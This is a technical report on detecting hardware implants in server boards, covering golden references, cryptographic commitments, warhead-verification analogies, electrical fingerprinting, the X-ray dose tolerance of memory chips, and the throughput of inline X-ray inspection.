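| Design files | Added, missing or rerouted parts and copper | The designer, or anyone who can edit the files | Reveals an implant that is not in the files |
| Known-good board | Almost any difference that the scanner can resolve | Its makers and anyone who has handled it | Misses it if the reference is from the same run |
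| Average of many boards | Changes to a minority of the boards | Anyone who can alter most of the boards or choose the sample | Misses it |
| Images from assembly | Later changes to that board | The assembler, or whoever stores the images | Misses it |

### A production run with the same implant in every board

Suppose a company orders 5,000 server boards, and someone at the bare-board factory edits the fabrication files. The design puts a two-pad resistor on the data line between the flash chip and the BMC. The attacker replaces the two pads with the eight-pad pattern for a resistor network, a small part containing several resistors, and connects some of the extra pads to power and ground. An accomplice at the assembler then loads a reel of microcontrollers that look like resistor networks.

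Every board now has a working implant in the same place, and it appears in all of the assembler's photographs. If the inspector picks one of the 5,000 boards as the known-good reference, subtracting its image from another board's image gives zero. Averaging the images of 200 boards to make the reference doesn't help either. The boards also pass the factory's electrical test, because the factory programmed the tester from the altered files.

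An inspector with the original design files would find eight pads on the board where the design has two, and a part that isn't in the bill of materials. This works only if the files come from the designer without passing through either factory. A copy from the bare-board factory would contain the eight pads.

The alternative is to take a sample board apart. A laboratory that opened the supposed resistor network would find a silicon chip. One board is enough because all 5,000 are the same, but a board may have more than a thousand parts, and the laboratory has to open the right one. Coarse X-ray images could narrow the search, since chips look different from resistors.

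If the attacker alters only some of the boards, the laboratory needs a larger sample. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered board, a random sample needs 29 boards if one in ten carries the implant and 299 if one in 100 does.

Neither check is enough if the implant is already in the design. An insider at the design company, or someone who has broken into its computers, could add the microcontroller to the schematic. The layout, fabrication files and bill of materials would then include it, so the board would match its design. A laboratory that opened the part would find the same microcontroller that the bill of materials lists. Only an engineer who asked what each part was for might object, and the attacker could give the chip a plausible job, such as monitoring temperature.

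### Keeping the reference current

Makers revise boards during production, and an inspector who uses a reference from the wrong revision will find differences all over a clean board. Approved alternative parts add more valid versions. If ten positions can each take a part from either of two suppliers, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Listing the approved appearances for each position is more practical than keeping an image of every combination. Inspectors can use the assembler's log of which reel supplied each part to narrow the list to the version that should be on a particular board.

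Each update also gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the reference. An attacker who can forge an engineering change notice, the document that authorises a revision, can get an implant listed as an approved part. An independent engineer should therefore review the reason for each change before anyone updates the reference.

A signed record can tie the images to one board. The maker computes a hash of the image files, a short number that changes if even one pixel is changed. The maker puts this hash in a record with the board's serial number, revision and parts log, then signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

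When a technician repairs the board, a new record contains the latest images and a hash of the previous record. Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe such a chain for arms-control declarations in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The chain commits the signer to the whole history, because a changed record would no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

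The signature protects the record, but it does not show that the board is clean. Two photographs of the same board have different hashes because of noise, so the inspector still needs the original images for the comparison. Someone could also move a serial-number label to another board. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a more secure label used on measuring equipment. It is a tag of reflective particles that identifies an object and, when applied across a joint, also shows tampering.

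After a repair, a technician can sign an accurate photograph of a board that now contains an implant. If the next inspector uses that photograph as the reference, the implant will pass inspection. The inspector should instead compare the new images with those taken before the repair, accept differences only where the technician declared a repair, and check those places against the design files.

### Secrecy and distrust

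A maker has good reasons to withhold its layouts. The layouts show competitors how it routes fast signals, and attackers which data lines to tap and which positions are empty. They could also help counterfeiters, as the close copy of Cisco's switch suggests.

The owner of the boards may not trust the maker's files. US authorities reportedly put trackers in server shipments without telling the buyers, and a foreign operator could reasonably fear that the maker's government had gone further and arranged an implant. The maker's reference might then include the implant. The operator can't supply the reference instead, because the operator is also a suspect.

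One solution is to choose reference boards jointly. The operator first submits a fixed list of serial numbers. A random number published later by an independent source determines which boards to take, so neither side can steer the choice. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random numbers in a similar way to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty. Each side could take some of the selected boards to its own laboratory and open a few. This procedure shows that the reference boards are typical of the stock, but if the whole production run carries an implant, the reference boards will carry it too. Adding boards from other factories and production dates helps only if the attacker did not also reach those.

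Another solution is for the maker to commit to its layout without revealing all of it. Suppose it divides the layout into 4,096 squares and hashes each square's data together with its own secret random number. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, and publishes that top hash before the inspection. To reveal a square, the maker gives the inspector that square's data and random number, along with 12 other hashes, one for each level. The inspector recalculates the top hash from these and compares it with the published one. The other squares stay secret, and the random numbers prevent anyone from confirming a guess about their contents.

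Philippe and colleagues proposed this structure, called a Merkle tree, for a North Korean declaration of nuclear sites. Their tree has an entry for every point on a grid covering the country, including points with no site. A board's maker would similarly have to commit to which squares were bare, so a chip added to one of them would conflict with the declaration.

The parties also have to trust the hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose one and combining the two so that the result is secure if either function is. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply this idea to tracking warheads with a protocol that combines American and Russian families of hash functions.

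A committed hash proves that the layout has not changed since the maker published the hash. If the layout already contained an implant by then, the maker has committed to the altered version. The layout also becomes less secret as inspections continue, because the maker has to reveal every square that an inspector checks.

### Warhead templates and information barriers

Arms-control researchers face a closely related problem, because an inspector must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. In the template approach, inspectors measure a reference item, which Yan and Glaser call the "golden warhead", and compare other warheads with it. Most proposed systems use gamma rays. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such system, TRIS from Sandia National Laboratories, needs only 16 numbers, each a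 measurement in one energy band.

Even these numbers could reveal secrets, so the equipment has an information barrier, which processes the measurement internally and displays only a yes or no. The warhead's owner worries that the barrier may leak data through an unknown channel, while the inspector worries that a hidden function may make it approve a fake. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) calls it "extremely difficult" to authenticate and certify these barriers.

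A jointly controlled board scanner could work the same way. Both sides would check, seal and guard the machine together, and it would report only whether a board matched. To make prior tampering harder, they could also follow the builders of an American warhead inspection system described by Yan and Glaser, who bought commercial hardware blind and selected units at random so a supplier could not easily prepare a special version for the inspection.

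Simple electronics offer another way to build trust. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier made from about 500 separate parts, mainly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. Inspectors can X-ray the parts and compare them with a declared circuit diagram, which they cannot do with the millions of tiny transistors in a digital chip. The device counts neutrons that pass through an object and arrive within agreed time windows. In a test with two windows, it distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for the golden copy, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

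Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave it to treaty negotiators to settle where trusted parts come from. The barrier therefore also depends on a golden reference.

Their approach would be hard to apply to a board scanner. A 0.01 mm scan of an accelerator module has 42 billion voxels, far too many for 500 analogue parts to compare. And if the result were only a yes or no, nobody could tell false calls from real alterations. As a compromise, the scanner could show only the small area around each alarm, while the maker reveals the matching square of its committed layout. More false calls would then expose more of the design to the inspector.

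A zero-knowledge comparison, a method that reveals only whether two things match, avoids recording the secret image at all. In the version proposed at Princeton, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image. If T is the reference image, a matching warhead gives

−T + T = 0

and the inspector sees a blank result. Yan and Glaser describe the method as still at the proof-of-principle stage. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later developed it as a working comparison of physical objects. With boards, ordinary variation would spoil the blank result. A solder ball slightly larger than the one in the reference would leave a visible ring, and enough of these rings would reveal the layout.

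All template methods need a genuine template. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests using a random warhead taken from a deployed missile during a surprise visit as the template, because a country that relies on nuclear deterrence has a strong reason to arm its missiles with real warheads. The argument is sensible, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the template's authenticity as an open question that can't be answered without classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

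The deterrence argument is much weaker for circuit boards. A fake warhead doesn't work, but an accelerator with an implant can do its normal job for years, so finding a board in service is no evidence that it is clean.

### Methods that claim to need no golden board

Some researchers try to avoid the problem with electrical fingerprints. An instrument sends a weak signal of varying frequency into the board's power wiring and measures how much returns at each frequency. The reflection depends on the capacitance C and inductance L of the parts and copper. In a simple circuit, it changes sharply near the resonance frequency

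f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

An added part changes the capacitance or inductance, which shifts the resonance. The measurement works without a view of the hidden layers, but it doesn't show where the change is.

Mosavirik and colleagues describe two such methods, and both start from a trusted state. The first compares boards with a golden sample. The second uses a measuring circuit built into a chip on the board. The chip stores fingerprints recorded from genuine boards in a trusted environment. To see how much genuine boards differ, the researchers measured two groups of ten development kits of the same model. They then made changes that included cutting a trace, adding a via and removing jumpers.

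Safa and colleagues wanted to replace the golden sample with a fingerprint simulated from the design files. They designed a board with 242 components and tested its 1.8-volt power wiring, adding capacitors in stages from none to nine. At each stage, they compared the measured reflection with simulations of every stage. They scored each comparison by its dynamic time warping distance, the sum of the differences that remain after the two curves are stretched or compressed to line up, so a lower score means a better match.

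| Capacitors in the simulated reference | Score of the matching board | Lowest score of a board with a different number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 1,205 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 60.2 |
| 7 | 170 | 715 |
| 9 | 212 | 1,210 |

For each simulated reference, the matching board scored lowest, which supports the basic idea. But no single limit works for all the references. A limit high enough to accept the nine-capacitor board, which scored 212, would also accept altered boards that scored 33, 41.8 and 60.2. Setting a separate limit for each reference would help, but for the three-capacitor reference the gap between the matching board and the closest altered board is only three points. In that case the missing capacitor belonged to a neighbouring power circuit, so it affected the measurement only indirectly.

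The results look worse when one board is compared against different simulations. The seven-capacitor board scored 170 against its own simulation but 60.2 against the simulation with five capacitors, so an inspector who chose the best match would have identified the wrong version.

Even on the bare board, the measured resonance was 17.2 MHz away from the simulated one, which the researchers attribute to impurities in the board material. With two capacitors, the resonance was at 234 MHz, and by the formula above, a 1 per cent increase in capacitance would lower it by only about 1.2 MHz. The scoring method tolerates shifts between the curves for good reason, but this tolerance can also hide the effect of a small implant.

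Safa and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect counterfeit capacitors. They had none, so they changed the simulated inductance by a factor of about ten and the resistance by a factor of 1.3, then compared the simulations with the same genuine boards. The scores rose to between 856 and 1,205. The researchers conclude that the method could detect counterfeits whose electrical behaviour differs from that of genuine parts. The result also shows that genuine boards fail if the verifier enters the wrong values, and the researchers acknowledge that even suppliers may not know the exact ones.

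Their method removes the need for a physical golden board but still requires accurate data on the parts and untampered design files, because an implant in the design files would also appear in the simulated fingerprint. The verifier also has to set a pass threshold based on expected variation.

In *PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System*, Bhunia (2022) instead trains software to recognise circuits that look like implants. The project used ten open-source designs, made 15 harmless variants of each and inserted artificial trojans into others. For implants made of separate components, the software reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on complete designs. It found 99.7 per cent of the designs containing trojans, and 94.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about one in eight clean designs.

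For implants built as a single custom chip, the software found every altered design, but only 86.2 per cent of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was also 86.2 per cent. A program that flagged every design as altered would produce the same pattern. If the figures come from one test set, the software recognised almost none of the clean designs. Bhunia nevertheless reports very high detection accuracy overall.

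The tests used circuit descriptions instead of physical boards. To apply the method to a real server, an inspector would first have to extract its netlist, for example from a CT scan. The researchers also trained the software on designs they assumed were clean, so it still had a golden reference, though not one for the board under test.

Chip researchers use similar substitutes for a golden reference. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes methods that compare a chip's measurements with one another or with predicted values. *LASCA* (2020) cites an earlier method that learns the normal range partly from a trusted simulation.

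| Method | What it avoids | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fingerprint of the same board | A separate golden board | A clean board at the first measurement |
| Simulated fingerprint | A physical golden board | Correct design files and component values |
| Software trained on other designs | A reference for this design | Clean training designs and an accurate netlist |
| Comparison within one chip | A golden chip | Parts that should behave alike and do not share the same alteration |
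| Prediction from a simulated chip | A golden chip | A trusted simulation model |

Harrison and colleagues recommend cryptography as the first defence for digital parts. If a processor encrypts and authenticates its data, even a well-hidden implant on the line cannot read the data or change it unnoticed. This works without an image of the line, but it assumes that the chips are genuine and their keys are secret. Power regulators and simple logic chips cannot use cryptography, so Harrison and colleagues conclude that checking them for tampering during manufacture still requires a golden reference.

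## What X-ray dose does to flash memory and DRAM

Every X-ray scan, whether it creates a golden reference or checks a board against one, adds to the radiation that the board's chips have absorbed. A chip's total ionising dose is the energy it has absorbed per unit of mass over its life, measured in grays (1 Gy = 1 J/kg = 100 rad). Lumafield, which makes CT scanners, says in its *Neptune electronics guidance* that ionising radiation doesn't affect bare boards, resistors, capacitors or inductors, but that flash memory is sensitive to the cumulative dose. A factory can therefore scan a bare board as often as it likes, but each scan after the memory chips are fitted uses up part of the dose they can tolerate.

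### How X-rays disturb a memory cell

A classic flash cell is a transistor with a floating gate, an extra piece of silicon surrounded by insulating oxide. Electrons on the floating gate raise the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the cell by checking this threshold. When the oxide absorbs an X-ray photon, electrons break free and leave behind positive charges called holes.

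*Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015) describes how X-rays affect flash memory. The X-rays create electrons and holes in the oxide around a cell's floating gate. Many of the electrons quickly leave the oxide. Some holes get trapped there, while others drift to the floating gate and cancel electrons stored on it. Some photons also give stored electrons enough energy to escape. Each of these effects shifts the cell's threshold voltage, and a large enough shift makes the chip read the wrong data.

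How large a shift the cell tolerates depends on how many bits it stores. A cell with n bits needs 2ⁿ distinct thresholds. If they spread evenly over a range W, the gap between neighbours is

gap = W / (2ⁿ − 1)

With three bits per cell, the gap is a seventh of what it is with one bit. With four bits, it is a fifteenth.

DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every cell at regular intervals, typically within 64 milliseconds. If C is the capacitance, ΔV the voltage the cell can afford to lose and I the leakage current, the cell holds its data for

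t = CΔV / I

Radiation raises the leakage current in a DRAM cell. If the leakage doubles, a cell that used to hold its data for 100 milliseconds holds it for only 50 and loses it before the next refresh. A cell that started at 300 milliseconds drops to 150 and still works.

Rewriting a flash chip can restore lost data by putting electrons back on its gates, but it can't repair lasting damage from charge stuck in the oxide. DRAM loses its contents whenever the power goes off, so lasting damage is the only concern for DRAM when scanning a switched-off server. Switching off the server also protects the chips, because power creates an electric field across the oxide that pulls electrons and holes apart before they can recombine.

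### Flash: slower erasing and lost data

Dogan and colleagues looked mainly for lasting damage. They repeatedly CT-scanned 12 unpowered NOR flash chips, the type that usually holds firmware, at 60 to 120 kV, 110 mm from the source and behind 1 mm of aluminium. None of the chips lost a bit, but the eight older ones, made with 400 nm technology, took longer and longer to erase. After 3.75 hours at 60 kV, the erase time of one had risen from 3.2 to 9.5 seconds. After the same exposure time at 120 kV, one chip failed to erase a block, and two hours later it could no longer erase or write.

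Part of the fault lay in the charge pump, which raises the supply voltage to the level needed for erasing. With m stages, a supply voltage V and transistors of threshold T, its output is

V_out = (m + 1)(V − T)

so a rise of 0.1 volts in T costs a five-stage pump 0.6 volts. The failed chip worked again for a while when the researchers supplied 12 volts from outside. But other chips also erased more slowly on 12 volts, so the cells themselves had changed.

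An X-ray scan can make a new flash chip look used in the erase-time test for recycled parts, so the inspector should measure the erase time before the scan.

The four 150 nm chips hardly changed in 7.75 hours. Dogan and colleagues explain that newer chips have thinner oxide, which traps less charge, and infer that scanning them may be safe. That reasoning concerns lasting damage, but stored data have become more fragile because smaller cells hold fewer electrons and often store data in more charge levels.

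For *Effects of x-ray exposure on NOR and NAND flash memories*, Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues worked with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which recovers memory chips from crashes, to measure data loss in unpowered chips. The first errors appeared at 250 to 450 Gy in 250 nm NOR chips and at 75 to 150 Gy in 48 nm NAND chips, the denser type used for storage. They write that normal CT scans corrupted neither type, but the CT test they describe used a NOR chip, and they give the dose of a CT scan as 150 to 200 Gy, which is above the level at which their NAND chips began to fail.

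Flash that stores three bits per cell can fail at far lower doses. In *Impact of X-Ray Exposure on a Triple-Level-Cell NAND Flash*, Gadlage, Kay and colleagues (2013) found errors at 0.5 Gy, after a few seconds under an inspection machine. The NAND chips that Sharma and colleagues tested withstood 150 to 300 times that dose.

Rohona and Bastin, in *X-ray Inspection of Radiation Sensitive Devices*, tested managed NAND, which combines flash with a controller that corrects errors. They programmed loose chips, X-rayed them in five-minute cycles and checked the data after each cycle. Every setting they tried eventually corrupted the data, though they say such chips can be scanned safely with the right settings. They usually tested only one chip per setting. Their employers sell chip programmers and X-ray machines.

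| Experiment | Flash memory | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | NOR, 400 nm | 80–120 kV, 1 mm aluminium | No lost data; erase failures from 3.75 hours |
| Dogan and colleagues | NOR, 150 nm | 60–120 kV, 1 mm aluminium | Little change in 7.75 hours |
| Sharma and colleagues | NOR, 250 nm, two bits per cell | Up to 120 kV | First errors at 250–450 Gy |
| Sharma and colleagues | NAND, 48 nm, one bit per cell | Up to 120 kV | First errors at 75–150 Gy |
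| Gadlage and colleagues | NAND, three bits per cell | Real-time inspection source | Errors at 0.5 Gy |
| Rohona and Bastin | Managed NAND, 15 nm | 80 kV, 3 W | Without zinc: passed at 5 minutes, failed at 10. With 0.15 mm zinc: passed at 30, failed at 35 |
| Rohona and Bastin | Managed NAND, 20 nm | 60 kV, 2 W | Without zinc: passed at 5 minutes, failed at 10. With 0.15 mm zinc: passed at 25, failed at 30 |

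The 20 nm chip and a replacement both failed in the second cycle at 80 kV and 3 W behind a zinc filter, even though this type should have been tougher than the other chip. Feature size is therefore a poor guide to a chip's X-ray tolerance.

Most current storage flash is 3D, with cells stacked vertically. These cells are larger than those of the last flat designs, and most makers now store the charge in an insulating layer instead of on a floating gate. Both changes could help, but many products store three or four bits per cell, which could offset the benefit. In gamma-ray tests at doses of up to 500 Gy, 3D chips with two bits per cell were worse at retaining data written after irradiation. *Effect of Radiation Exposure on the Retention of Commercial NAND Flash Memory*, by Oldham, Chen and colleagues, also reports a significant effect on retention under some circumstances. A chip can therefore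 accept new data after a scan but lose it sooner than it should.

The flash chip that holds a BMC's firmware is usually NOR with one bit per cell, so it probably tolerates a far higher dose than storage flash does. Technicians can remove plug-in drives before a scan, but not storage chips soldered to the board.

### DRAM: no early failures, but an open question

Bernard and Blish, in *Considerations for Minimizing Radiation Doses to Components during X-ray Inspection*, list rough damage thresholds of 150 to 500 Gy for DRAM and 50 to 150 Gy for flash. They warn that published thresholds vary by orders of magnitude. Gadlage's 0.5 Gy result shows that the flash figure is no longer a safe guide, and the DRAM figure is for outright malfunction. Ditali, Ma and Johnston, in the memory maker Micron's 2007 study *X-Ray Radiation Effect in DRAM Retention Time*, consider ordinary inspection doses too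 small to cause failure but still caution against latent damage.

The most relevant recent test comes from Intel. In *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly*, Gupta, Chng and colleagues (2025) studied DRAM mounted on a processor package with no heat spreader to shield it. In the version published by SMT007 Magazine (2025), they exposed the package in steps of 0.5 Gy and ran a memory test after each step. They found no errors, even at 3.5 Gy, three times the DRAM maker's limit.

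That limit must be about 1.2 Gy, far below the older thresholds. Exceeding it didn't break the memory at once in the test, but a program that runs at the normal refresh rate can't detect cells whose retention has only become shorter. Gupta and colleagues call for ageing studies. A more sensitive test, run before and after the scan, would heat the memory and lengthen the time between refreshes until cells began to fail.

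High-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside an accelerator's processor, uses the same kind of cell, so the Intel result is a reasonable first guide. A stack of twelve dies, each 0.05 mm thick, removes only about 4 per cent of a 60 keV beam, so every die receives nearly the full dose. An accelerator also has many times more memory than a laptop processor, so it is more likely to contain a weak cell. If such a cell fails and the chip has no spare for it, the owner can't replace the memory without replacing the whole package.

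### What determines the dose of a scan

For a given machine and voltage, the dose follows roughly

dose ∝ F P t / r²

where P is the tube power, t the exposure time, r the distance from the source to the chip, and F the fraction of the dose that passes through any filter.

Distance from the source has the largest effect on dose rate. In an example from Bernard and Blish, moving a board from 2.0 to 6.9 mm from the source reduced the dose rate to a twelfth, and the image remained useful for analysis. However, moving the board farther away reduces magnification. Finer detail also requires more photons. By the noise formula given earlier, halving the voxel width raises the dose about 16-fold.

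Studies disagree about how much tube voltage affects the dose rate. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.48 Gy per minute at 50 kV and 10 watts, and 2.72 Gy per minute at 120 kV and 12 watts. Gupta and colleagues found that voltage hardly mattered if the power stayed the same. Machines differ in their tubes, windows and built-in filters, so an inspector has to measure the dose on the machine in use.

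The low-energy photons that a filter removes are also the most harmful to memory, because silicon and oxide absorb them strongly. Sharma and colleagues exposed NOR chips to single-energy synchrotron beams. Errors began after 9 minutes at 12 keV and after 24 minutes at 25 keV. The team reports times instead of doses, so some of this difference may come from unequal beam strength.

On one inspection machine, 0.4 mm of aluminium lowered the dose rate from 3.85 to 0.86 Gy per minute, and 0.3 mm of copper lowered it to 0.19. But Gupta and colleagues found that copper spoiled the image, while aluminium of the same thickness did not.

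Zinc is the usual recommended filter, though engineers disagree on how thick it should be and how much it helps. In *Filter optimization for X-ray inspection of surface-mounted ICs* (2002), the AMD engineers Blish, Li and Lehtonen recommend about 0.3 mm of zinc at 45 kV, but a conference paper by Blish and colleagues with the same title and year recommends about 0.02 mm. Bernard and Blish say 0.10 to 0.15 mm reduces the dose roughly 100-fold, whereas Rohona and Bastin give a factor of five. The chip tests support the lower figure, since the 15 nm chip failed after 30 to 35 minutes with zinc and after 5 to 10 without it, so it lasted three to seven times as long.

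Dosimeter readings need correction too, because dosimeters absorb X-rays differently from silicon. According to NIST's tables, silicon absorbs more than seven times as much energy per gram as air at 30 keV, but only about twice as much at 100 keV. An inspector therefore has to know the beam's spectrum to convert a reading into the dose in silicon. Sharma and colleagues used lithium fluoride dosimeters and mention no conversion, so the dose in the silicon may have been several times higher than their figures.

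### A dose budget

The number of scans a chip can undergo is

N = permitted lifetime dose / dose per scan

The permitted dose is hard to establish. Gupta and colleagues write that limits for DRAM are "not clear or readily available". NXP's *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021) recommends keeping the total dose, including repeat inspections, far below 1 Gy. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* limit the dose to 0.15 Gy, behind a zinc filter, for two families of programmable logic chips that contain flash. Microchip warns of failed programming, ageing and possible loss of data retention at higher doses.

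The table uses Microchip's limit and the 1.2 Gy implied for Intel's DRAM. The doses for the single view, the inline scan and laminography are estimates based on dose rates from Sharma and colleagues.

| Scan | Dose | Scans within 0.15 Gy | Scans within 1.2 Gy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-dose inspection reported by Blish and colleagues | 0.0006 Gy | 250 | 2,000 |
| Single one-second view, 85 kV | 0.008 Gy | 18 | 146 |
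| Inline three-dimensional scan, 10 seconds, aluminium filter | 0.14 Gy | 1 | 8 |
| Laminography of one field, 6 minutes, copper filter | 1.1 Gy | 0 | 1 |
| Manual inspection, about 30 minutes | 15–20 Gy | 0 | 0 |
| CT scan, about an hour | 150–200 Gy | 0 | 0 |

Blish and colleagues found that some suppliers' machines gave up to 10,000 times their lowest dose, or about 6 Gy, so the inline estimate could be far off for a particular machine.

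One factory scan at 0.14 Gy is within both limits. If the board then goes through the same scan every year for five years, the six scans add up to about 0.86 Gy, which is within the DRAM limit but nearly six times the limit for the logic chips. To stay within both limits, each scan would have to deliver no more than 0.025 Gy. If the true dose in silicon is five times the reading, even the DRAM can undergo only one scan.

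Scanning a board in many fields also exposes chips outside the field being scanned. An accelerator module needs 74 fields at 0.01 mm resolution, as calculated earlier. If each of the other 73 fields gives a memory chip 1 per cent of a full dose, the chip's total dose rises by 73 per cent. Repeat scans after false calls add to this, so the dose budget needs a reserve.

### Protecting the memory

NXP recommends narrowing the beam to the part under inspection and irradiating chips from the back, where the package frame and the silicon filter the X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found that a NOR chip with a copper plate behind its die lost no data in six hours at 120 kV when the plate faced the source. But on a board with chips on both faces, the best direction may differ from chip to chip. A lead cover protects a chip from X-rays from any direction but hides it from the inspector, and an attacker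 who knew the shielding plan could put an implant under the cover.

In a factory, the simplest precaution is to program the firmware after the X-ray scan. For a board already in service, the inspector can hash the firmware before and after the scan. Comparing the hashes reveals lost data, but not how close the cells are to failing. Frontgrade's *UT8QNF8M8 64Mb QCOTS Nor Flash X-ray Inspection Considerations* (2025) therefore recommends reprogramming flash after any X-ray inspection. Even then, the company won't guarantee that an exposed chip keeps its data for the specified time.

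Reprogramming also gives someone a chance to install altered firmware. The inspector should check the maker's signature on the new copy, write it with separate equipment, and read the chip back directly instead of relying on the BMC to report its own contents.

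## Throughput, false calls and cost of inline X-ray inspection

An inline X-ray machine scans each board as it moves down the production line, so it has to keep up with the machines before it. Shichiro writes in *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* that customers of the machine maker Omron commonly ask for a board of about 200 by 200 mm to be inspected in 30 seconds or less. Scanning a whole server board finely enough to find altered traces takes many times longer.

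### The cycle time of one board

Suppose a machine needs T_load to load, align and unload a board, and scans it in n fields of view. If t_move is the time to reach the next field and t_exp the time to capture all its views, the board takes

T = T_load + n (t_move + t_exp)

This assumes that the software reconstructs one field while the machine scans the next. If the machine has to wait for the software, the reconstruction time t_rec also counts for every field:

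T = T_load + n (t_move + t_exp + t_rec)

With 10 µm voxels, a square detector 3,000 pixels wide covers a field 30 mm wide, so a board of 500 by 400 mm needs 17 × 14 = 238 fields. Assuming 4 seconds per field, 3 for the views and 1 for the movement, the scan takes nearly 16 minutes, plus loading.

| Voxel width | Field width | Fields | Time at 4 seconds per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 µm | 90 mm | 30 | 2 minutes |
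| 20 µm | 60 mm | 63 | 4 minutes |
| 10 µm | 30 mm | 238 | 16 minutes |
| 1 µm | 3 mm | 22,378 | 25 hours |

The last row is far too optimistic because finer voxels also need many more photons, as calculated earlier. The other rows leave out overlap between fields. With 20 per cent overlap, the 10 µm scan needs 357 fields and takes 24 minutes.

Slow reconstruction software can take as much time as the scan. If reconstruction takes 6 seconds per field and the machine waits for it to finish before scanning the next field, 238 fields take 40 minutes. Reconstructing one field while scanning the next reduces this to about 24 minutes, the time needed for reconstruction, which is slower than scanning.

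The assumed detector, with 9 million pixels, is also generous. Omron's *VT-X700 / VT-X900* lists detectors of 5 and 4 million pixels for two machines that inspect semiconductors. A square detector with 5 million pixels would need 414 fields at 10 µm. The VT-X900 can resolve 0.3 µm, but it inspects an area of at most 330 by 330 mm, so the example board wouldn't fit.

### What makers claim

Four seconds per field is close to the published figures. In *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*, Shichiro reports that capturing one field took 7.7 seconds on an older Omron machine, which stopped for every view, and 3.2 seconds on its successor, which keeps moving. One customer's board then took about 35 seconds instead of 70, within the 37 seconds its production line allowed. The later paper reports a further cut of about 30 per cent in capture time, which would bring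 it to 2.2 seconds. Nordson claims 3 seconds per field in *AXI X Series*. With one second added for movement, capture times of 2.2 to 3.2 seconds per field give 13 to 17 minutes for the example board at 10 µm.

Omron's best-known claim, from *VT-X750*, is that the machine inspects all of a medium-sized board in about 20 seconds, not counting loading. At 2.2 seconds per field, that is enough time for nine fields. With the 3,000-pixel detector, nine fields would cover a 250 by 250 mm board at 30 µm, the machine's coarsest setting, but 10 µm would take 81 fields. Omron doesn't say which resolution the 20 seconds refer to.

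Several makers build machines large enough for AI server boards. Omron's XL model takes boards of up to 1,200 by 660 mm and 15 mm thick. ViTrox's *The Latest Series of V810i AXI Solution* (2021) announces a model designed for server boards that accepts boards of 1.3 by 1.3 metres and 25 kg. Test Research has a model for boards of 1,000 by 660 mm, with resolutions from 7 to 25 µm across the series, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *New high throughput X-ray inspection system*. Test Research claims the series is up to 20 per cent faster than its previous one, and I-Connect007 reports Saki's claim that a new model halves the cycle time. Neither claim includes a time for a particular board.

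Tall parts can rule out the finer resolution settings on these machines. The specification for an older standard ViTrox model allows 50 mm of clearance above the board at 23 µm, but only 11 mm at 6 µm. Thick metal has a similar effect. Omron's VT-X850, which has a 160 kV tube for heavy and densely shielded assemblies, resolves 15 µm at best.

All these speeds come from the makers, and independent timings of current machines are hard to find. Laboratory scans are far slower. Liu and colleagues exposed each field for six minutes, so 238 fields would take about 24 hours. With the same tube and geometry, a 3-second capture collects 1/120 of the photons, which makes the noise about 11 times as large relative to the signal.

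Inline machines also take fewer views. EPP Europe's *Solutions for every inspection task from Nordson* gives a maximum of 16 slanted images per reconstruction, whereas Liu and colleagues used 360. If the 16 views are simply added together, a trace on another layer can leave 16 ghosts, each with about 6 per cent of the trace's full contrast. A solder ball is still easy to recognise in such an image, but a cut or moved trace may not be.

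### Selected joints or the whole board

Factories save time by X-raying only where they expect faults. They know the position of every solder joint, and a camera can already check most joints at the edges of parts, so X-rays are needed mainly for joints under packages. Shichiro writes that factories used Omron's slower machine mostly to inspect samples away from the line, or in the line for key parts only. Nordson's machines take a single view from above for simple parts and reconstruct a volume only where parts overlap heavily.

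Coarse images are also sufficient for inspecting solder joints. At 30 µm per pixel, a ball 0.5 mm wide spans about 17 pixels, enough to measure its shape, while a trace 0.13 mm wide spans four and a bond wire less than one. According to an older article on I-Connect007, the permitted rates of escapes and false calls should determine the inspection time, but the line's throughput normally does. Throughput pressure also affects the inspection of advanced packages. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026), a case study of CoWoS, notes that the limits on inline inspection restrict both field of view and resolution.

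Scanning only selected fields fails against an attacker who knows which fields the machine scans and puts the implant elsewhere. Choosing the fields at random for each board helps only a little. If the machine scans a tenth of the board, it has a 10 per cent chance of covering a small implant's location. A search for unknown additions to a single board therefore has to cover the whole board.

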